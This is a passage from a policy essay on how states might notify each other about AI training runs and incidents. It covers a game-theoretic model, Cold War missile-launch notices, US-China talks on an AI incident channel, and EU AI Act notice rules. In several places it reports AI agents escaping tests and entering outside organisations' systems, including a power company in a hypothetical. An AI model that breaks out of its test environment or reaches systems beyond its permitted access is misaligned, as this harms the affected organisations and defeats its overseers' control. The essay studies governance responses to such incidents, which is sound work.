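| 0.75 | 11% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% | Impossible |

So making notices less revealing can encourage states to notify as much as better detection can. If inspectors would find a secret data centre only 20% of the time, a state with δ = 0.9 would still notify when *c* is 1 or 2, but not when it is 3. Governments that expect someone to win the race soon (bottom row) care little about later rounds, so even certain detection may not persuade them to notify.

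Disputes unrelated to AI also raise the necessary chance of detection. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each round that a dispute over Taiwan or trade ends the exchange, regardless of either side's conduct on AI. That lowers δ from 0.9 to 0.81. The necessary chance of detection then rises from 4% to 8% when *c* is 1, and from 33% to 70% when *c* is 3.

The two countries aren't equals, although the game treats them as equals. The country with the better models reveals more in its notices and may learn less from its rival's. If it gains 2 from its rival's notice and loses 3 from its own, it is better off with no exchange, and the other country would have to offer it something else to take part.

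The game also leaves out several ways to cheat or fail. A state could report its ordinary models and hide the important one. A company might hide a training run from its government, or a government might wrongly accuse an honest rival. Real governments would probably suspend an exchange for a few months instead of ending it forever, and a milder penalty deters cheating only if detection is more likely. A single secret model might give one side a permanent lead, which would make all later rounds worthless. The game also excludes countries such as Kenya, which might suffer from a model that neither side reported.

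The game is too pessimistic because it omits the benefit a state can get from its own notice. If the notice stops a rival from mistaking an accident for an attack, *c* may be close to zero or even negative.

### How rivals announce missile launches

The United States and the Soviet Union told each other about missile tests because of that benefit. In 1971 they agreed to report nuclear accidents and unexplained incidents to each other immediately, and to give advance notice of launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. An agreement signed in Moscow in May 1988 extended advance notice to every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. The launching state must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. It does not have to describe the missile's design or the purpose of the test.

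Both sides have largely kept to the 1988 agreement for almost four decades. When Russia suspended the New START arms control treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the data about its nuclear forces that the treaty required, but said it would keep announcing launches. The United States also kept announcing its launches. Launch notices therefore continued through a crisis that ended the more revealing exchanges, as we would expect from the game.

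The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, has a weaker record. More than 140 states have subscribed, promising to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets and to publish yearly declarations about their programmes. The Code is a political commitment without inspections or penalties. The United States sent no launch notices under it until around 2010, and Russia suspended its own in protest in 2008. Many subscribers still fail to file their yearly declarations, and China, Iran and North Korea have never joined.

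However, China has given notice outside the Code. It agreed in 2009 to exchange launch notices with Russia, and in September 2024 it told the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. The Pentagon welcomed the notice as a way to avoid misunderstandings, but the government of Kiribati, a Pacific island state, said it had received none. Bilateral notices about AI could leave out smaller countries in the same way.

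A notice is also useless if it does not reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off Norway and thought it might be an American missile. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike. The rocket was scientific, and Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crew.

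These examples show that deep mistrust doesn't rule out prior notification. But missile launches are an unusually easy case. Satellites and radar detect them within minutes, so a notice gives away little and a failure to notify is obvious. A training run is hard to detect from outside, and a notice of one would reveal much more about a country's progress. A training run also wouldn't be mistaken for an attack. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign power company could be, much like an unannounced missile launch, and that kind of incident is closer to what the United States and China have discussed.

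### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed an official AI dialogue but didn't formally set one up. That month the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suggested starting the dialogue with how to test models for the most extreme risks.

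On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lim and Kok report that Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work. China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The idea therefore moved forward in talks led by economic officials rather than soldiers or AI experts.

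Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published short lists of what they had agreed. The White House released its list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. As ChinaTechNews quotes it in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by the State Council and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has almost the same wording but refers to "AI" throughout.

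Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence." The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The two governments probably mean the same thing, but they should settle on one definition, because a lawyer could argue that an ordinary chatbot isn't super intelligent and that its failures don't count.

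The Chinese statement also says that the two armed forces will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

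ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before their release. This is the closest the talks have come to impact assessment. But the exchange he described would cover methods, and a country can explain how it tests models without reporting any model's results.

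The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi was promoting cooperation even before the talks, according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026). At the summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). However, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but said that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition".

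The most specific outcome concerned weapons. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying both leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering "major" military actions and operations, which is much narrower. Neither version requires the two states to notify each other.

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue session due in November. By early December neither government appeared to have published terms for the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

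### What the channel still lacks

Bessent wants a channel that the United States and China can use to promptly warn each other about serious incidents involving their own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). According to the article, public statements do not cover who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The right-hand column lists possible ways for the two sides to fill these gaps.

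| Open point | Public position so far | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents | "Serious" ones, or ones that threaten national security | Any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into the other country's important systems, or an agent that its developer can't stop |
| Whose models | The sender's own | Also models that criminals have stolen or copied |
| Speed | "Prompt" | A first message within hours, with details later |
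| Content | None | Time, affected systems, how to block the agent, and a contact |
| Staff | None | An office in each capital, open day and night, with technical experts |
| Follow-up | None | The recipient confirms receipt and can ask questions or request help |
| Companies | None | A legal duty to tell their own government at once |

### Why alerts came before prior notification

Most incident alerts have a low *c* in the game. The other side may already have noticed the break-in, so an alert reveals little, and the other side would probably discover a failure to send one. Incidents serious enough for the channel should also be rare. A country would have to send pre-training notices several times a year, however, and each could reveal something that its rival had no other way to learn.

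A president can also see the benefit of an alert more easily. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to American servers and suspect the US military. If Washington explains the accident within hours and tells Beijing how to block the agents, Beijing has less reason to retaliate. A notice six months earlier that the model was being trained would not have helped much.

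Washington could agree to the channel without a new law from Congress. It couldn't reliably promise notices of training runs, because no American law requires companies to report their plans. An alert system also restricts nobody. When Trump agreed to it in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, ChinaTechNews reports. Beijing objects to measures that could stop China from catching up, according to Lim and Kok, but an alert system wouldn't do that.

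Some alerts carry risks for the sender, though. If thieves copied the example model's weights and American officials suspected Chinese intelligence, a call to Beijing would warn the suspects. Reporting an accident with a secret military model would reveal that the model existed. The sender also admits that something from its territory caused the harm, and the recipient may suspect that the "accident" was deliberate. The first alerts will therefore probably concern companies' agents that have already entered systems in the other country.

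Alerts cannot replace prevention. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, presents hotlines as one layer of defence for when prevention has failed. If someone used a model to help design a pathogen, a warning after its release could come too late to prevent many deaths.

### Will anyone use it?

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two countries could set up an alert system before they trust each other, as long as they accept that they share some vulnerabilities. He thinks contact points, categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts early in a crisis and avoid miscalculation.

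According to the magazine War on the Rocks, the Cold War rivals Washington and Moscow used the hotline they set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis dozens of times. In 1983, when the two governments hardly trusted each other, the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises".

The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. They announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls also went unanswered after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China did not use the separate defence telephone link during the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the dispute over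 a Chinese balloon in 2023. Even when that link works, a call requires 48 hours' notice, about as long as OpenAI took to trace and disclose the Hugging Face attack.

Communication between the United States and China has sometimes gone better. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* lists a crisis in October 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that the United States would attack before its presidential election. The top American general, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming.

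Sun seems right that two rivals can agree on alerts without trusting each other, but the agreement won't make either one answer a call. China has sometimes avoided contact to show anger, and it may do so again. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug in November, but also unresolved disputes over chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' doubts that the truce will last.

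Better design could reduce the problem. Under the 1988 agreement, each country sends written notices to a special centre that the other keeps open day and night, so notification doesn't rely on leaders answering calls. An AI alert could work the same way, since the recipient can block an agent without discussing it. Logogram argues that existing hotlines also lack people with the expertise to judge an AI incident, and that the two governments have no shared definitions for such incidents. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled partly on the two armed forces' talks about encounters at sea. Officials who meet twice a year would at least recognise the name on an urgent message. They could also run drills, which would expose, before a real incident, gaps like the one that kept Norway's letter from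 reaching the Russian radar crew.

Companies may be a bigger obstacle than diplomats, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that a company hasn't reported. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism lacks private-sector involvement. He considers it within easy reach, but said the question is whether the two sides will use it effectively. Australia, a US ally, waited three months to hear about the Medicare breach, so China can hardly expect to hear sooner under present rules. China's four-hour deadline for most network operators would get some information to Beijing much faster, but Beijing doesn't have to pass it on.

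### Notices that rivals might accept next

The position Trump took in Shenzhen makes a general treaty unlikely while he is president. Two countries could still exchange short notices, because that wouldn't create the global rules he rejected. Xi's call for coordination is more encouraging, but it doesn't commit China to disclosing its training runs. A country that is slightly behind can support cooperation in general while keeping the details secret.

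The two sides could start with testing methods, as Carnegie suggests and Bessent expects. Carnegie reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. If officials agreed on how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, for example, a later notice could cite that test and both sides would understand it.

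As a second step, states could notify each other a few days before a developer releases a model publicly. This would reveal very little, because the developer is about to announce it anyway. At least one Chinese developer has already left enough time for such notice with an open-weight model. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online well before it uploaded the weights.

The two governments could also announce large hacking tests in which agents might reach the internet. Such a notice would be the closest equivalent to announcing a missile launch. It would give the dates, a contact and perhaps the network addresses, without describing the model. If strange traffic appeared, the other side would know whom to call. It shouldn't assume that the traffic was harmless, since a state could announce a test to disguise an attack.

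Notice before training would come last because it reveals the most. To reduce the risk that one side receives a notice without sending its own, the governments could send their notices to a neutral country, which would forward both at the same time. For the example model, the notice could state only that a run between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP will start that spring, without giving the site or number of chips.

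## Using market access rules instead of a treaty

A country with a big enough market can require developers to report to its own regulator before they sell a model there. It then doesn't have to wait for the United States and China, or rely on notice from the state of origin. It doesn't need a treaty either, because a government can set conditions for products on its own market without asking other governments first.

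The EU uses market access rules in its AI Act, which covers American and Chinese developers and requires something close to notice before training. But developers notify only the EU, so a country like Kenya may learn very little from the notice.

### What developers must report to the EU

The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company does this when it first supplies the model there in the course of business, even free of charge. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps the technical documents for ten years and deals with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

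The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Commission can change this threshold or designate a model below it as having systemic risk. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". *Recital 112*, an introductory paragraph of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, notes that developers usually know before a run starts that it will pass the threshold, because they allocate computing power in advance.

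Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more questions.

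Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each signatory writes a framework that describes how it assesses dangers and which safeguards it will need at each level of risk. The signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model in the EU. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework also includes an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. Other governments would find that forecast very useful.

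Before releasing a model, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, according to the law firm BCLP. Incident reports are due within two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days for most incidents.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of the paperwork, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The developer of the example model would have to give notice even if it planned to publish the weights.

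### The example model in Brussels

Pre-training the example model takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU threshold. The table uses the same invented dates as before and assumes that the developer has signed the code and settles its training plan on 1 February.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Two weeks have passed since the developer settled its plan | Notice that the model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP |
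| 1 March | Pre-training starts | Nothing new |
| 15 March | The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP; deadline for confirming the framework | The unredacted framework, by 22 March |
| 22 April | Pre-training ends | Nothing new |
| 1 July | Public release in the EU | The model report, before the release |
| After release | Any serious incident | A report, within two to five days for the cases above |

If the developer claimed it hadn't known the total in advance, its notice would be due by 29 March, two weeks after the run passed the threshold. Even then, more than three weeks of pre-training would remain.

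The same model would not have to be reported under California or New York law. European officials could therefore know about a Californian training run that no American official had heard of, through a rule that needed no American consent.

The Act does not impose a standstill, however. The developer can release the model shortly after sending in the model report, without waiting for approval.

### Enforcement since August

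The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the EU had amended the Act to delay other obligations, mainly for high-risk uses of AI (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), but it left the two-week notice in place (European Commission, *Article 52*, updated text). The amendments also made the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). For models already on sale when the duties began in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

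The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or have independent experts do so, and require safeguards. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which Christoph estimates would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. In the most serious cases, it can have a model withdrawn or recalled.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the weights, and make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do. The closest European equivalent to a standstill is the Commission's power to keep a model off the market while it investigates, which it can use if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and the developer appears to have broken the rules.

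So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It prefers to start with informal talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, counted more than 30 recipients worldwide.

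The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic matter most here because they followed the Hugging Face attack and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the requests as an investigation of both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Office wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments they couldn't escape from. None of these accounts mentions a fine or a recall.

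The AI Office is also short of people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030. A panel of 60 outside experts also helps the office, and held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October (European Commission).

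### Certifying countries instead of companies

The EU checks each developer separately. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check countries instead. It would certify that a country's own regulators met minimum standards for AI, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. The regulators would deal with the companies, so a country wouldn't have to show its frontier developers' secrets to an international body. A poorer country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies for it.

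Trade measures would pressure countries to join. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting AI chips to those countries. Sanctions often fail because each government hopes others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with uncertified countries could lose access to the other members' markets.

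The standards could require every member to collect notices of large training runs and send them to the others. If the United States were certified, Kenya would get the short notice about the example model from Washington. If it weren't, members would have to ban goods made with American AI, which would be extremely expensive for them and hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether its designers used the example model. The chip ban would also be weak without the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips.

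Trager and colleagues accept that the scheme may have to start with a few countries. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a precedent for this kind of pressure. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and nearly every country eventually joined. But those chemicals were much easier to identify at a border than the output of a language model, and substitutes were being developed.

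### Relying on another country's regulator

In December 2024 the British government was preparing a bill on frontier AI. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, reported on an expert meeting about how the bill could influence developers abroad. They wanted Britain to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and to keep the power to act directly in emergencies. They also hoped for a "London Effect", in which foreign companies and governments copy well-designed British rules.

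The proposed backstop would apply the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. That condition depends on harm instead of sales, so it could cover a model that nobody offers in the UK. It is closer to the International Law Commission's approach than the EU's rule is. It would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or customers in the country.

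The assurances can be no more reliable than the foreign regulator's information. For the example model, American officials might have nothing to pass on, and Britain would have to use its emergency power or ask the developer directly. In practice, Britain still asks developers for access to advanced models, which the UK AI Security Institute gets through voluntary agreements, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

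### A condition that middle powers could set together

*Treaty-Following AI* mentions another option, in which middle powers allow AI agents into their markets only if the agents meet certain standards. The article is mainly about agents designed to refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. A group of countries could combine the two ideas by admitting only agents that follow a treaty they have all joined, for example one that forbids breaking into hospital networks. The article treats such agents as a technical possibility that still needs work.

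A similar condition could support notification. The countries would agree on a public register of large training runs and admit a model only if its state of origin had registered the run before it began, or its developer had done so if the state did not. An American company could then give notice even if the US government refused to. The more than 20 countries whose leaders signed the Call for Control could be a starting group, although the Call does not commit them to this.

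Acting together matters because the cost of a report hardly depends on the size of the market. Suppose that meeting one country's reporting rules costs a developer $5 million a year, and that it makes $1 million a year in profit there. It will probably leave. If ten such countries accept the same report, the cost is still about $5 million but the profit at stake is $10 million, so it will probably stay. (All of these figures are invented.)

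### Models that never reach the market

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. This exemption fits poorly with the Act's requirement to give notice before training has finished. The Commission reads the Act as requiring developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the code also covers the period before release. But a developer with no plans to sell a model in Europe can reasonably argue that the Act doesn't apply to it. The Act also excludes AI systems for purely military use.

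The Hugging Face attack, which mostly involved an unreleased model, showed why this matters. Foo (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their incidents by 31 July. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

European lawyers and politicians now disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. The exemption leaves out "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, which doesn't describe an agent's accidental escape well. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would look at each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the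 European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". It is hard to see how a test in California puts a model on the European market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, argues that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" once an agent is operating in the real world. That is a good policy argument, but the EU would do better to amend the text than to hope that a court agrees with him.

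### Developers that stay away

A developer can also avoid the rules by not selling in Europe. When Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, its terms gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could use products that others had built on the model. Europe could still face much of the risk from a model that its developer does not offer there.

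Claude Mythos Preview is a stronger example. By May 2026, Anthropic's talks with the AI Office had not given European officials access to the restricted model. LaCasse (2026), in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, reports that a Commission spokesman promised to obtain access, if needed, once the enforcement powers began in August. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model. Regulators therefore can't rely on competition between developers, though it may help them.

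In June, a US government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from European customers. The EU can't pressure a company by threatening to exclude it from the European market when the company's own government has already stopped it from exporting.

Excluding a model from the European market also protects Europe less than it seems to, because a criminal in another country can still use the model to attack a European hospital. Article 93 of the Act expressly lets the Commission restrict models from the market, although Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office couldn't. He also said that a restriction might not matter if the model remained available on the internet, and he is right about open-weight models.

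### One regulator's files

The AI Office has to keep developers' trade secrets confidential. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and the code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports if needed to deal with the risks. The AI Office does not share the full documents outside the EU. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined to answer when journalists asked in September which versions of the models were available in the EU. If the Commission won't disclose that, Kenya is unlikely to see test results.

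Kenya might get round this by asking the Commission for a confidentiality agreement. The Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, where necessary, if they have agreed on how to protect it. But the Commission would not have to sign such an agreement, or to share any particular report under one.

The reports may also leave out what Kenya most needs to know. The Act tells developers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", meaning risks to the EU. A developer could test its filters thoroughly in French and German and never try Kiswahili. Kenyans would still benefit if the developer made the model safer for everyone, which is often cheaper than maintaining a separate European version, but they would have no way to ask for tests in Kiswahili.

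### Small markets and retaliation

Kenya could copy the EU's law, but its market is too small to give the law the same force. If a developer earned 20% of its worldwide revenue in the EU, a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would cost it about two months of EU revenue, which would hurt but not give it a reason to leave. If it earned 0.1% of its revenue in Kenya, the same fine would equal 30 years of Kenyan revenue. The developer would leave, or never come, and Kenyans would lose a useful service. A smaller fine would avoid this, but a company could treat it as a minor expense.

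Larger economies also have reason to worry about retaliation by the developer's government. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, and named the AI developer Mistral among them.

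These disputes were mainly about taxes and rules for online platforms. A demand for the weights of a frontier model could provoke a harsher response, because an American president could treat it as a threat to national security and forbid the company to comply. The Commission can probably avoid this by asking for the notice and the model report, and saving its power to demand weights for emergencies. A coalition of middle powers would have to be even more careful, because many of its members would depend on American chips and Washington could pressure them one at a time.

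### What Kenya would learn

The table compares the AI Act with the kind of treaty described in earlier sections. The last column assumes that the state of origin has joined the treaty.

| Event | The AI Office, under the Act | Kenya, under the Act | Kenya, under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training run | Notice, probably before training | Nothing | Short notice on a public register, with the planned tests |
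| Tests can't rule out a listed danger | Details in the model report, before release | Perhaps a published summary | A public summary before internal use, and details if it accepts the secrecy rules |
| Release | Can demand changes or a withdrawal in the EU | No say | Time to comment and ask for safeguards, but no veto |
| An agent enters a Kenyan system | A report if the incident is serious enough and the Act covers the model | Whatever the Commission or the developer chooses to tell it | A direct alert |
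| The model stays out of the EU | Probably nothing | Nothing | The same as for any other model |

The treaty looks much better for Kenya, but the United States and China are unlikely to sign one soon, and the EU's rules already exist. The EU could also make those rules more useful to other countries, because the Act does not specify when a model must appear on the Commission's public list. The Commission could list the developer's name and the expected release date as soon as it received the two-week notice, leaving out anything confidential. For the example model, Kenya would then have more than four months' warning without a treaty.
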